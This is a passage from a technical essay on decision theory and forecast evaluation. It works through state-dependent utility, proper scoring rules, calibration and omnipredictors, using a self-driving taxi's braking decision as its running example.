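- Sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- Same ranking of outcomes: the designer ranks any two outcomes the same way given any event, except events that make no difference to any preference.
- Same ranking of events: if the designer would rather bet on event A than on event B for one prize, the same holds for any other prize.
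- Non-triviality: the designer prefers some act to another.
- Small events: if the designer prefers f to g, the states divide into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome of f or g on just one of them doesn't reverse the preference.

The last axiom requires infinitely many states, so a state might also have to specify the results of an endless series of coin tosses. Savage proved that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there are a probability measure P and a utility function u such that the designer prefers the act with the higher expected utility. He also proved that P is unique and that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

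The proof first derives the probabilities. If the designer is indifferent between winning a prize when the pedestrian steps out and winning the same prize on a coin-toss event with probability 0.1, then stepping out has probability 0.1. Once every event has a probability, each act amounts to a lottery, and an argument like von Neumann and Morgenstern's gives the utilities.

P is unique only because u depends on the outcome and not on the state. The axioms require the designer to rank late above crash in every state, but not to treat late as equally bad in every state. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls the assumption that it is equally bad a convention, because no pattern of choices could refute it. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Partially Ordered Preferences*, say this assumption can't be expressed in Savage's language.

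### Two priors for one set of choices

Suppose two analysts watch the designer's choices about braking. The first thinks that the designer believes 10% of pedestrians step out, and the second thinks the designer believes that half do. They attribute different losses to the designer:

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of stepping out | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of failing to brake | 199 | 39.8 |
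| Cost of needless braking | 1 | 1.8 |
| Expected loss from driving on | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Expected loss from braking | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The analysts agree about every choice between braking and driving on, even when the taxi has a camera. After any observation, each analyst predicts braking if 19.9 times the probability of that observation given stepping out is greater than 0.9 times its probability given staying. Both therefore predict that the designer will want the taxi to brake on an alarm and drive on without one.

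Other bets can rule out some versions of the second analyst's account. Suppose the analyst says that the loss is always 1.8 for lateness and 41.6 for a crash, which gives the regrets in the table. The designer should then be indifferent between being late only if the pedestrian steps out and being late only if the pedestrian stays. The first analyst predicts a strict preference for being late only if the pedestrian steps out, because the expected loss is then 0.1 instead of 0.9. If the designer has that preference, the second analyst can reply that the loss for lateness is 1.8 when the pedestrian stays but 0.2 when the pedestrian steps out, and that the loss for a crash is 40. The regrets are still 1.8 and 39.8, and both analysts now predict the designer's preference.

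This kind of adjustment lets the second analyst match the first on every act. Karni's general construction uses any bounded function γ that assigns a positive number to each state s. It multiplies the probability of each state by γ(s) and divides the utilities in that state by γ(s), so γ(s) cancels in every product of probability and utility. Dividing all the new probabilities by the same constant makes them add up to 1 without affecting the ranking. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that when there are finitely many states, the new probabilities can be any positive numbers that add up to 1. The earlier example of the designer who cared three times as much about events on icy roads is a case of Karni's construction.

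It can be unclear which account, if either, treats the outcomes as constant. Baccelli adapts an example by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane about two currencies. Suppose a euro buys one dollar if it rains and half a dollar if it stays dry, and someone is indifferent between winning a euro if it rains and winning a euro if it stays dry. If a euro is worth the same to them in both states, they think the chance of rain is one half. But in dollars, the first bet pays one and the second pays half, so if a dollar is worth the same to them in both states, they think the chance of rain is one third. An analyst who gets a definite probability from these bets has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a particular currency is worth the same in both states.

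The statistician Herman Rubin published axioms in 1987 that leave out the convention. As Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, explains, Rubin starts from the options that a person would choose from each menu, where a menu also includes random mixtures of its options. Five axioms give a utility function U for each known state, unique up to a positive affine transformation. A sixth, equivalent to the sure-thing principle, implies that when the state is unknown, the person maximizes a weighted sum

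w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Multiplying U₁ by 5 and dividing w₁ by 5 leaves their product unchanged, so the weights need not be probabilities. Rubin compares the states to the members of a group. Two people's utilities have no common unit, and neither do the designer's utilities in the state where a pedestrian steps out and the state where the pedestrian stays put.

Rubin didn't think this should worry a decision maker, who can maximize the weighted sum without splitting the weights into beliefs and values. That's right as long as the two never need to be separated. The weights in the complete class theorem have the same ambiguity, since multiplying all the losses in one state by a positive number changes the prior that goes with each admissible rule but not which rules are admissible.

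### Defending the loss by itself

Engineers often do split the weights, because one team may estimate probabilities while another sets the losses. Suppose a new system correctly gives a certain pedestrian a 2% chance of stepping out. With losses of 199 and 1, driving on has an expected loss of 3.98 and braking has 0.98, so the taxi should brake. With losses of 39.8 and 1.8, driving on has about 0.80 and braking about 1.76, so it should drive on. The two losses fitted the designer's earlier choices equally well, but only with their own priors. (Evidence that takes the first analyst from 10% to 2% would take the second from 50% to about 16%, and both would still predict braking.)

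A company therefore can't defend a penalty of 199 just by saying that it reproduces the designer's choices. It can defend the penalty and the 10% chance together on that basis, or it can use evidence about the probability. Karni mentions a similar danger in insurance, where an insurer that misreads a customer's beliefs and utilities may predict today's choices correctly, then respond to new information with a policy that the customer accepts but that gives the wrong incentives.

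### Evidence about the probabilities

The economist Jacques Drèze pointed out that we can learn more from someone's choices when that person can influence which state occurs. Suppose sounding the horn lowers the chance of stepping out from 10% to 5%. We get the second analyst's probabilities from the first's by multiplying the chance of stepping out by 5 and the chance of staying by 5/9, which turns 0.1 and 0.9 into 0.5 and 0.5. With the horn, the same multiplication turns 0.05 and 0.95 into 0.25 and about 0.53. These add up to about 0.78, so they aren't probabilities, and the second analyst can no longer match the first without making the losses depend on whether the taxi used its horn.

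Baccelli proves a general version for finitely many states. The probabilities are unique if the person's actions lead to as many linearly independent distributions over the states as there are states. The proof assumes that the value of an outcome in a given state doesn't depend on the action, so it excludes a designer who minds the noise of the horn. This assumption can't be fully tested by observing choices.

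Karni's own solution combines actions that influence what happens, information that arrives before the choice, and monetary bets on the result. In one of his examples, someone gets a cholesterol test, decides on a diet and exercise, and buys health and life insurance. The theory uses bets whose payments exactly offset the direct effect of good or bad health on the person's well-being. These bets replace Savage's constant outcomes, and the person's choices reveal which bets they are. It makes sense to offset a broken windscreen with money, but a taxi designer may deny that any payment would make killing a pedestrian as good as not killing one, in which case no such bet exists.

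Baccelli also shows that, under the same assumptions, choices can reveal more about someone who doesn't maximize expected utility. A person who considers several priors and judges each act by its lowest expected utility in effect uses different probabilities for different acts, as if the person could influence the state. Their choices may then identify the whole set of priors. But the set may reflect their dislike of uncertainty as well as their beliefs. The result also doesn't help a designer who follows Savage's axioms.

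The simplest reply is to ask the designer how likely they think the pedestrian is to step out. Baccelli sets verbal reports aside because he is examining what choices alone can establish, a restriction that economists often impose. A taxi company has no reason to impose it on its own designer. A scoring rule can reward honest answers if the reward is worth the same to the designer whether or not the pedestrian steps out.

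The company can also estimate the probability from its logs. If 10% of pedestrians in comparable situations stepped out, dividing 19.9 by 0.1 and 0.9 by 0.9 gives losses of 199 and 1. These losses are correct only if the designer also assumed 10% when choosing. If the designer thought that half of pedestrians step out, the losses behind those choices were 39.8 and 1.8, and the taxi should combine them with the 10% from the logs. It would be safer to show the designer the logs before asking for any choices.

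Finally, the company can check the convention by asking the designer about standard gambles whose prizes specify both the outcome and what the pedestrian did. These gambles are hypothetical, since nobody can offer a pedestrian's behaviour as a prize, but they put the losses in both states on one scale. The designer might say that being late is just as bad after braking for someone who stepped out as after braking for nothing. If the designer instead says that passengers forgive the first delay but complain about the second, the taxi needs a different loss for each.

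## Deriving a loss for predictions from the decisions they serve

Suppose the taxi company has settled how bad a needless stop and a crash are, using evidence that separates those values from anyone's beliefs about pedestrians. It still has to train the part of its software that predicts, for example, how many minutes late a trip will be or how likely a pedestrian is to step out. Engineers score these predictions with a separate loss, which they often choose by habit. That loss determines which number is best to predict and how much each kind of mistake counts.

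### What each loss elicits

Suppose the taxi's last three trips to the airport ran 0, 0 and 10 minutes late, and the next trip is equally likely to turn out like any of them. The software has to give the passenger a single predicted delay of x minutes.

| Loss | Best prediction | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 3.33 | mean |
| Absolute error | 0 | median |
| 0.9 per minute predicted too low, 0.1 per minute too high | 10 | 90% quantile |

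The total squared error over the three trips is 2x² + (10 − x)², which is smallest at x = 10/3. The total absolute error, for x between 0 and 10, is 2x + (10 − x) = x + 10, which is smallest at x = 0. The tilted loss in the last row has a total of 0.2x + 0.9(10 − x) = 9 − 0.7x, which falls until x reaches 10. More generally, suppose each minute too low adds α to the loss and each minute too high adds 1 − α. As x rises, the expected loss changes at the rate (1 − α)P(delay ≤ x) − αP(delay > x), which simplifies to P(delay ≤ x) − α. Raising the prediction therefore reduces the expected loss until the probability that the delay is no longer than x reaches α.

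Here we can derive the loss from the passenger's decision. A passenger who uses the prediction to decide how early to leave will wait at the airport if it is too high and miss part of check-in if it is too low. If a minute of lateness is nine times as bad as a minute of waiting, the passenger needs the tilted loss. A dispatcher who wants to know the total taxi time for a hundred trips needs the mean.

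Small technical adjustments to a loss can change its target. Engineers who worry about outliers often use Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If it becomes linear at an error of two minutes, the best prediction for these trips is 1 minute, which is neither the mean nor the median. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats the best prediction under this kind of loss as a target in its own right, with quantiles and expectiles, which generalize the mean, as limiting cases. Multiplying each squared error by one plus the delay, so that longer delays count for more, also changes the target, moving the best prediction from 3.33 to about 8.5 minutes.

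A forecaster who is asked for one quantity and graded on another can score worse than someone who knows nothing. On these trips, forecasting the correct mean gives a total absolute error of 13.3, while always forecasting "no delay" gives 10. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that this mismatch can rank skilful forecasts below an ignorant no-change forecast in realistic cases. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) proposes telling forecasters in advance either the loss or the quantity they should report.

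Naming the quantity still leaves a choice of loss. Gneiting shows that the mean is the best prediction under exactly the losses called Bregman functions, which have the form

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

for some convex function φ, where y is what happens. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. Choosing φ(t) = t⁴ gives a different loss that is also smallest at 3.33 for the three trips, but it can rank two imperfect forecasters differently.

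Some quantities have no such loss. Suppose some loss made the variance of the delay the best report. Reporting 0 would then be best if the delay were certain to be 0, and also if it were certain to be 10. Reporting 0 would still have to be best if each delay had a 50% chance, because the expected loss of any report is then the average of its losses in the two certain cases. But the variance in that case is 25, so no such loss can exist. Software that needs the variance therefore has to predict something else as well, such as the mean, or predict the whole probability distribution.

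### Scores for probabilities

The taxi needs a probability x that the pedestrian at the kerb steps out. Let y be 1 if the pedestrian steps out and 0 otherwise. A scoring rule is a loss S(x, y) for such forecasts. If the true probability is p, the expected score is pS(x, 1) + (1 − p)S(x, 0). The rule is proper if x = p minimizes the expected score for every p, and strictly proper if no other x does.

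Absolute error fails the test. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)x, so a forecaster who thinks an event has a 10% chance minimises it by reporting zero. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a starker example, in which someone draws one ball from an urn containing a red ball, a green ball and a blue ball. Whichever ball comes out, giving each colour a probability of 1/3 produces a total absolute error of 4/3, while giving each colour zero produces a total of 1.

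The two best-known strictly proper rules are the Brier score, (x − y)², and the logarithmic score, which is −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it does not. The expected Brier score equals (x − p)² + p(1 − p), so the best report is p.

Leonard Savage found the general form of a proper score in 1971. For a fixed report x, the expected score plotted against p is a straight line from S(x, 0) at p = 0 to S(x, 1) at p = 1. Properness means that the lowest line at each p is the one for x = p. The lowest points of a family of straight lines form a concave curve, and each line touches that curve at its own x. Conversely, any concave curve gives a proper score if we take S(x, 0) and S(x, 1) to be the heights of the tangent at x when p = 0 and p = 1. For the Brier score, the curve is p(1 − p). At p = 0.1 its height is 0.09 and its slope is 0.8, so the tangent runs from 0.01 to 0.81, which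 are the Brier scores for a forecast of 0.1. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove the result for any finite number of outcomes, using rewards instead of losses.

Turning the curve upside down gives a convex function φ. If a forecast that is certain and right scores zero, then

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

This is the Bregman formula again, because the probability of a yes-or-no event is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score has φ(t) = t², and the logarithmic score has φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t). Replacing y with p in the formula gives how much reporting x instead of the true probability p adds to the expected loss.

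Strictly proper scores all have the same best report, but they can differ enormously in how much they penalize other reports. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 100 possible labels, where one label should get a probability of 0.901 and each of the others 0.001. A model that gives the first label a probability of 1 incurs an expected penalty of about 0.01 on the Brier score. The penalty is less than 0.0001 on the spherical score, which divides the probability of the observed label by the Euclidean length of the probability vector, and infinite on the logarithmic score.

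These differences can change rankings. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four sets of solar-flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts have a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but a worse average logarithmic score (infinite against 0.587). A single flare on a day given zero probability is enough to make the average logarithmic score infinite.

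### Locality and the logarithmic score

One way to narrow the choice is to require the score to be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. When there are more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that is local.

Suppose a pedestrian might stay, walk out or run out, and write sᵢ(qᵢ) for the score when outcome i occurs after a forecast of qᵢ. Assume that the sᵢ are differentiable and that every probability is positive. The expected score is the sum of pᵢsᵢ(qᵢ), and properness requires it to be smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. At that point, moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another can't reduce the expected score, so

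pᵢsᵢ′(pᵢ) = pⱼsⱼ′(pⱼ)

for every pair of outcomes. Now fix the probability of staying and shift probability between walking and running. The side of the equation for staying hasn't changed, so the side for walking can't change either, even though the probability of walking has. Thus qsᵢ′(q) is a constant, the same one for every outcome. Calling it −λ and integrating gives

sᵢ(q) = aᵢ − λ ln q.

Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012) state this result in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* and note that λ must be positive. The constants aᵢ don't affect which report is best. The derivation fails when there are only two outcomes, because each probability then determines the other, which makes every score local, including the Brier score.

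In some tasks, the actual loss from a forecast is logarithmic. Grünwald and Dawid give data compression and a kind of repeated gambling as examples. If the company compresses its trip logs, a record given probability q takes −log₂ q bits to store, so a record given probability 1/8 takes three bits. In the gambling example, suppose a gambler spreads all their money over the outcomes, putting a fraction qᵢ on outcome i, which pays oᵢ for each unit staked. When i occurs, their money is multiplied by qᵢoᵢ. If they want it to grow as fast as possible over many bets, the loss on each bet is −ln qᵢ − ln oᵢ, which has the form given in the theorem.

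For language models, the case for locality is mostly computational. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible texts of 100 such pieces. The logarithmic score requires only the probability of the text that occurred, while the Brier score of a whole text requires a sum over all possible texts. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring one piece at a time, so that each sum covers only the vocabulary. The logarithmic score serves as a proxy for the quality of the text, and they report that training with the Brier or spherical score instead can substantially improve translations and summaries, including those of LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

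Locality is a poor fit when some wrong outcomes are closer to the truth than others. Suppose a pedestrian walks two metres into the road. Two forecasts each gave that distance a 10% chance, but one split the remaining 90% between one and three metres, while the other put it all on the pedestrian staying at the kerb. Both get the same logarithmic score, although the first gave the taxi a much better warning.

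### Neutrality and the Brier score

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, showed that four conditions leave only the Brier score, up to a choice of zero and unit:

- Symmetry: renumbering the outcomes doesn't change the score.
- Elongational invariance: adding an outcome with zero probability doesn't change the score.
- Incentive compatibility: the score is strictly proper.
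- Neutrality: the expected penalty for reporting q when the truth is p equals the penalty for reporting p when the truth is q.

Neutrality does most of the work, as the yes-or-no case shows. Setting the penalty for reporting x when the truth is p equal to the penalty with x and p swapped, and rearranging, gives

φ(p) − φ(x) = (p − x)(φ′(p) + φ′(x))/2.

The left side is the area under the graph of φ′ between x and p. The right side is the area of the trapezium formed by joining the ends of that graph with a straight line. The two are equal for every x and p only if φ′ is a straight line, which makes φ quadratic and the score a multiple of the Brier score. The logarithmic score isn't neutral, because its penalty for saying 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5 is about 0.51, while its penalty for saying 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1 is about 0.37.

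Selten wanted to compare the predictive success of rival theories in experiments. If nobody wants to favour either theory in advance, it is reasonable to require that the gap between them be the same whichever is true. For the taxi, the gap depends on which probability is true. With the earlier costs of 199 for a miss and 1 for a needless stop, its braking threshold is 0.005. If the true probability is 0.001 and the forecast is 0.05, the taxi stops when it should have driven on, which raises the expected cost by 0.8. If the two probabilities are swapped, it drives on when it should have stopped, which raises the expected cost by 9.0.

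Selten also objected to the logarithmic score, in a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote. He argued that using it implies that small differences between small probabilities matter a great deal, and that giving zero probability to something merely very improbable is "an unforgivable sin". He found this value judgement unacceptable. For scoring theories he may be right, since one unlucky zero can ruin an otherwise good record. But the difference between 0.004 and 0.006 determines whether the taxi brakes at the kerb. A forecast of exactly zero is also especially harmful there, because under Bayes' rule no later alarm from the camera can raise it.

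### From a decision to a score

Instead of starting from conditions on the score, the company can start from what the taxi will do with the forecast. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, describe the construction. Let L(y, a) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y, and let a(x) be the action with the lowest expected loss for someone who believes x. Then define

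S(x, y) = L(y, a(x)).

So the score of a forecast is the loss the taxi would incur by acting on it. This score is always proper, because if the true probability is p, no action has a lower expected loss than a(p), and reporting p leads to that action.

For the taxi that either brakes or drives on, the score is 199 if the forecast was below 0.005 and the pedestrian stepped out, 1 if it was above 0.005 and the pedestrian stayed, and 0 otherwise. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.006 and 0.99 both make the taxi brake and so get the same score.

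A third action adds a second threshold. Suppose the taxi can also slow down, with these losses:

| | Pedestrian stays | Pedestrian steps out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive on | 0 | 199 |
| Slow down | 0.2 | 20 |
| Brake | 1 | 0 |

Slowing down is best when the probability is between about 0.11% and 3.8%. We can rebuild the table from two yes-or-no decisions. The first is whether to slow down at all, with a loss of 0.2 for slowing needlessly and 179 for wrongly failing to slow. The second is whether to go on to a full stop, with a further loss of 0.8 for stopping needlessly and 20 for wrongly failing to stop. Each entry in the table is the sum of the losses from the two decisions, and the score for the three-action problem is the sum of their scores.

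*Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) uses the general construction to define privacy. An organization planning to publish statistics first specifies how much privacy it would keep under each decision an adversary might make. For example, it might count its privacy as lost if the adversary can name a sufficiently short interval that contains the secret value. If the adversary makes the decision that is worst for privacy given their beliefs, the result is a proper score for those beliefs. The organization can then judge a release by how much it is likely to improve that score.

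### Every score is a mixture of simple decisions

The taxi's three actions gave a sum of two simple decisions. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that something similar holds for every proper score for a yes-or-no event. Take a decision with threshold θ, and scale the costs so that a needless stop costs θ and a miss costs 1 − θ. Write s_θ(x, y) for the cost of acting on forecast x. Under mild technical conditions, any proper score is, apart from an amount that depends only on the outcome, a weighted total

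S(x, y) = ∫ w(θ)s_θ(x, y) dθ

over thresholds from 0 to 1, where the weights w(θ) are never negative. Weight can also sit on single thresholds, as in the taxi's case.

When φ is smooth, Savage's formula gives the weights as w(θ) = φ″(θ). If the pedestrian steps out, a forecast of x leads to a miss at every threshold above x, so the total loss is the integral of φ″(θ)(1 − θ) from x to 1. Integrating by parts gives φ(1) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(1 − x), which is S(x, 1), and the case where the pedestrian stays works the same way. The Brier score has a constant weight of 2. The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. A score is strictly proper if its weight is positive almost everywhere, because the thresholds between a wrong forecast and the true probability then have positive total weight.

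*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) extends this result to point forecasts, including the quantiles and means from the start of this section. So a loss for the delay, too, is a set of weights on decisions with different thresholds.

Philosophers who score beliefs by their accuracy alone need strictly proper scores for their arguments, but find it hard to say why other measures of accuracy are illegitimate, or which proper score is right. Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to answer both questions, starting from practical value. Someone who doesn't yet know which decisions they will face can assess a belief by the average loss it would lead to across those decisions, and this average is a proper score. Its weights reflect how often the person expects each kind of decision to arise and how much will be at stake. The right score can therefore differ between people, and between propositions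 for the same person.

By this standard, the Brier score suits the taxi badly. It puts half its weight on thresholds above 0.5, which apply only when a needless stop is worse than hitting a pedestrian, and only 1% on thresholds below 0.01. The logarithmic score puts relatively more weight on low thresholds, but it puts just as much on those near 1. An engineer who chooses either score is implicitly judging which decisions matter, even if they only wanted a standard measure of accuracy.

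### Two forecasters

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 10 of 1,000 crossings. Forecaster A always gives a probability of 0.004, and forecaster B always gives 0.05. The taxi brakes when the forecast probability is above 0.005, so it never brakes when using A's forecasts and always brakes when using B's.

| Total over 1,000 crossings | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 9.94 | 11.5 |
| Logarithmic score | 59 | 81 |
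| Errors, calling "steps out" above one half | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the taxi's decisions | 1,990 | 990 |

A's forecasts do better on both standard scores and tie on the number of errors, but acting on them leads to about twice the loss. They lead to ten misses with a loss of 199 each, or 1,990 in total, while the other forecasts lead to 990 needless stops with a loss of 1 each.

Schervish's weights explain the disagreement. A and B lead to different actions only at thresholds between 0.004 and 0.05. At a threshold θ in that range, A loses 10(1 − θ) from its ten misses and B loses 990θ from its 990 needless stops, so B is better if θ is below 0.01 and A is better if it is above. On the Brier score, B gains about 0.04 from the thresholds below 0.01 and loses 1.6 on those above. On the logarithmic score, it gains about 3.2 and loses 24.7. The taxi's threshold is in the range where B is better,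 but both scores give more total weight to the thresholds above 0.01.

B isn't a good forecaster in general, because it overstates the danger fivefold. In a task where a miss was only 49 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold would be 0.02 and A would have the lower total loss, 490 against 990. In the original task, a third forecaster who always said 0.01 would match B's total loss of 990 and beat both A and B on the Brier and logarithmic scores. If a model can learn the true probabilities, any strictly proper score will do, given enough data. The weights matter when it can't, because they then determine which errors remain after training.

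Scoring forecasts by the taxi's costs alone has drawbacks. The score changes only when a forecast crosses 0.005, so it gives a learning program no indication of whether a small adjustment helps. It also depends heavily on a few rare events. If the true rate is 1%, fewer than five pedestrians would step out in about 3% of batches of 1,000 crossings, and in those batches A would have a lower cost than B. Finally, if the company later changes the cost of a miss from 199 to 49, the threshold moves to 0.02, where a forecaster trained around 0.005 may be no use.

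What *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* calls a Murphy diagram plots the cost of each forecaster's decisions at every threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that if one forecaster's curve is lower throughout, that forecaster is better on every proper score and for every decision maker. In their solar-flare data, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts beat the Korean agency's in this way. A's and B's curves cross at 0.01, so the company has to say which thresholds it cares about. If it is sure only that a miss costs between 99 and 999 times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is between 0.001 and 0.01, where B's decisions never cost more than A's.

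For training, the company can spread the weight around its best estimate instead of putting it all on one threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a family of scores, due to Buja and others, whose weights follow a Beta distribution. Weights proportional to θ(1 − θ)³⁹⁷ average 0.005 and are positive at every threshold between 0 and 1, so the score is strictly proper. This score ranks B above A. To justify these weights, the company would have to explain why its decision thresholds cluster around 0.005 and how far from it they might fall. A weather service whose forecasts go to farmers, airlines and road crews can't explain its weights so easily, and may want predictions that work for many losses at once.

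## Learning before the loss is known

A taxi company may have to train its pedestrian model before anyone has settled how much loss to assign to a miss, and a weather service never learns most of its users' losses. Either could train its model without knowing the loss if the model could learn the true probabilities. The best action depends only on the loss and the true probability that a particular pedestrian steps out, so the company could use the same probability with a braking threshold of 0.005, 0.02 or any other value.

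In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) start from this fact but point out that learning the true probabilities from data is impossible in general. The taxi's camera rarely records the same scene twice, so the company usually sees only one outcome per scene, which isn't enough to tell a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.1. When a model doesn't match the true probabilities, the loss used in training affects which errors remain.

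### Calibration and multicalibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability v, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases where they forecast v. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives an example of miscalibrated forecasts. The forecast chance of rain is 40% on half the days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30% will take it every day, though the actual chance exceeds 30% on only half the days. Changing the 40% forecasts to 20% and the 60% forecasts to 80% fixes this for users with any threshold.

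Calibration is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who gives every pedestrian the overall rate also meets it. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 to prevent unfair treatment of subgroups, is stricter. In Gopalan and colleagues' version, the company first picks a comparison class, a set of models that each turn a camera scene x into an action c(x), and then groups the pedestrians by forecast. The forecasts are multicalibrated if, for every model c in the class, the covariance between c(x) and the outcome y within each group is close to zero. Its absolute value, averaged over the groups, must be at most some small α.

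### One predictor for many losses

An omnipredictor is a single predictor that does nearly as well as the best model in the comparison class on every loss in some family, even though the best model may differ from loss to loss. Once someone chooses a loss, a simple function turns each forecast into an action, and the expected loss of these actions is at most δ above that of the best model for that loss. Gopalan and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor, with δ = 2αB, for all losses that are convex in the action and change by at most B per unit of action. In their result, the function picks the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability.

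The proof uses a group of pedestrians who all have the same forecast p, a fraction p of whom step out, and any rival model c.

1. Replace the rival's actions with two numbers, its average action for those who step out and its average action for those who stay. Since the loss is convex, this can't raise the rival's expected loss. (No real model could act this way, because it would need to know the outcome.)
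2. Replace both numbers with the rival's average action over the whole group. Multicalibration keeps the three averages close together, so this adds at most 2αB to the expected loss, averaged over the groups.
3. The rival now takes the same action for everyone in the group. The best such action is the one that minimizes expected loss at probability p, which is the action the omnipredictor takes.

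Suppose the camera records whether a pedestrian is at the kerb's edge and whether they are looking at a phone, and the company has 1,000 pedestrians of each kind. (The figures are invented.)

| | Number who step out | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the edge, on a phone | 40 | 0.04 |
| At the edge, no phone | 10 | 0.01 |
| Back from the edge, on a phone | 10 | 0.01 |
| Back from the edge, no phone | 1 | 0.001 |

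The comparison class has four rules: brake for people at the edge, brake for people on phones, always brake, and never brake. The forecasts are multicalibrated for this class, since the two kinds of pedestrian with a forecast of 0.01 step out equally often. A taxi for which a miss is as bad as 199 needless stops should brake when the forecast is above 0.005, while a delivery robot for which a miss is as bad as 49 should brake when it is above 0.02.

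| Total cost | Taxi | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake at the edge (or for phones) | 4,139 | 2,489 |
| Always brake | 3,939 | 3,939 |
| Never brake | 12,139 | 2,989 |
| Act on the forecasts | 3,139 | 1,989 |

The same forecasts do better than the best rule for each vehicle. A company that had trained only the taxi's best rule would have the rule "always brake", which doesn't help it work out what the robot should do.

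The forecasts don't have to be the true probabilities. Suppose it rains half the time, and the pedestrians with a forecast of 0.01 step out 2% of the time in rain and never in dry weather. The forecast is then wrong for every one of them, but the costs in the table stay the same. A taxi that took account of rain would avoid another 1,000 needless stops, but the guarantee doesn't require this because none of the four rules takes account of rain.

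Convexity is essential to this theorem. In a counterexample from Gopalan and colleagues, three features are each on or off at random, and the event happens when an even number are on. No single feature correlates with the event, so always forecasting one half is multicalibrated for every weighted sum of the features. Acting on that forecast is right half the time, while the rule "at least two are on" is right three quarters of the time. Multicalibration for a set of scores therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will do as well as rules that apply a threshold to those scores.

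A second proof avoids convexity. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) presents it by comparing real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the forecasts. In the simulation, acting on the forecasts is optimal by construction. Calibration makes the predictor's own expected loss the same in the simulation as in reality. Writing f(x) for the forecast and ℓ(y, a) for the loss from action a, a rival's real loss differs from its simulated loss by the average of

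(y − f(x)) × [ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x))].

A condition called multiaccuracy makes this average zero, so no rival can do better in reality either. The condition covers losses that aren't convex, but it is defined in terms of the losses, so the company has to specify the family of losses before training.

### How much data it takes

The second route also needs fewer examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that reaching a calibration error of ε takes about 1/ε² examples, while multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ when the number of subgroups grows as ε shrinks. Omniprediction takes only about d/ε², where d measures the combined complexity of the losses and comparison models. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) gives algorithms that achieve this rate for a broad family of losses, including all bounded proper losses.

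The difference is large for the taxi because a miss is much worse than a needless stop. If a miss has a loss of 1, then a tenth of the loss from a needless stop, per crossing, is an error ε of about 0.0005. Ignoring d, constants and logarithms, 1/ε² is then about 4 million crossings and 1/ε³ is about 8 billion. These are worst-case rates, and a particular city may need far fewer crossings.

Until 2026, the predictors with the best general rates made random forecasts, so two identical pedestrians could get different ones. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a way to remove the randomness that increases the data needed by at most a logarithmic factor. Earlier deterministic methods needed about 1/ε⁶ examples for multicalibration, and the rate for one omnipredictor included a 1/ε¹⁰ term.

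The guarantee can also cover many populations at once, such as pedestrians in different cities. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, minimizing infinitely many losses on infinitely many tasks can take about as much data as minimizing one loss on one task.

A company that already has a model can accept a weaker guarantee, which compares the new forecasts only with increasing adjustments to that model. Such adjustments can't add information that the model missed. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that Pool Adjacent Violators, a standard method from 1955, gives an omnipredictor for this comparison class. The method merges neighbouring forecasts wherever the higher one has a lower observed frequency.

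### Decision calibration

Even ordinary calibration needs too much data when there are many possible outcomes, because each forecast is a list of probabilities and the company has to check the outcomes for every list its model might produce. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, require only that the forecasts be right about the losses that matter to users. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a family of losses if the average loss calculated from the forecasts equals the actual average loss, for every loss in the family and every decision rule that is optimal for some loss in the family.

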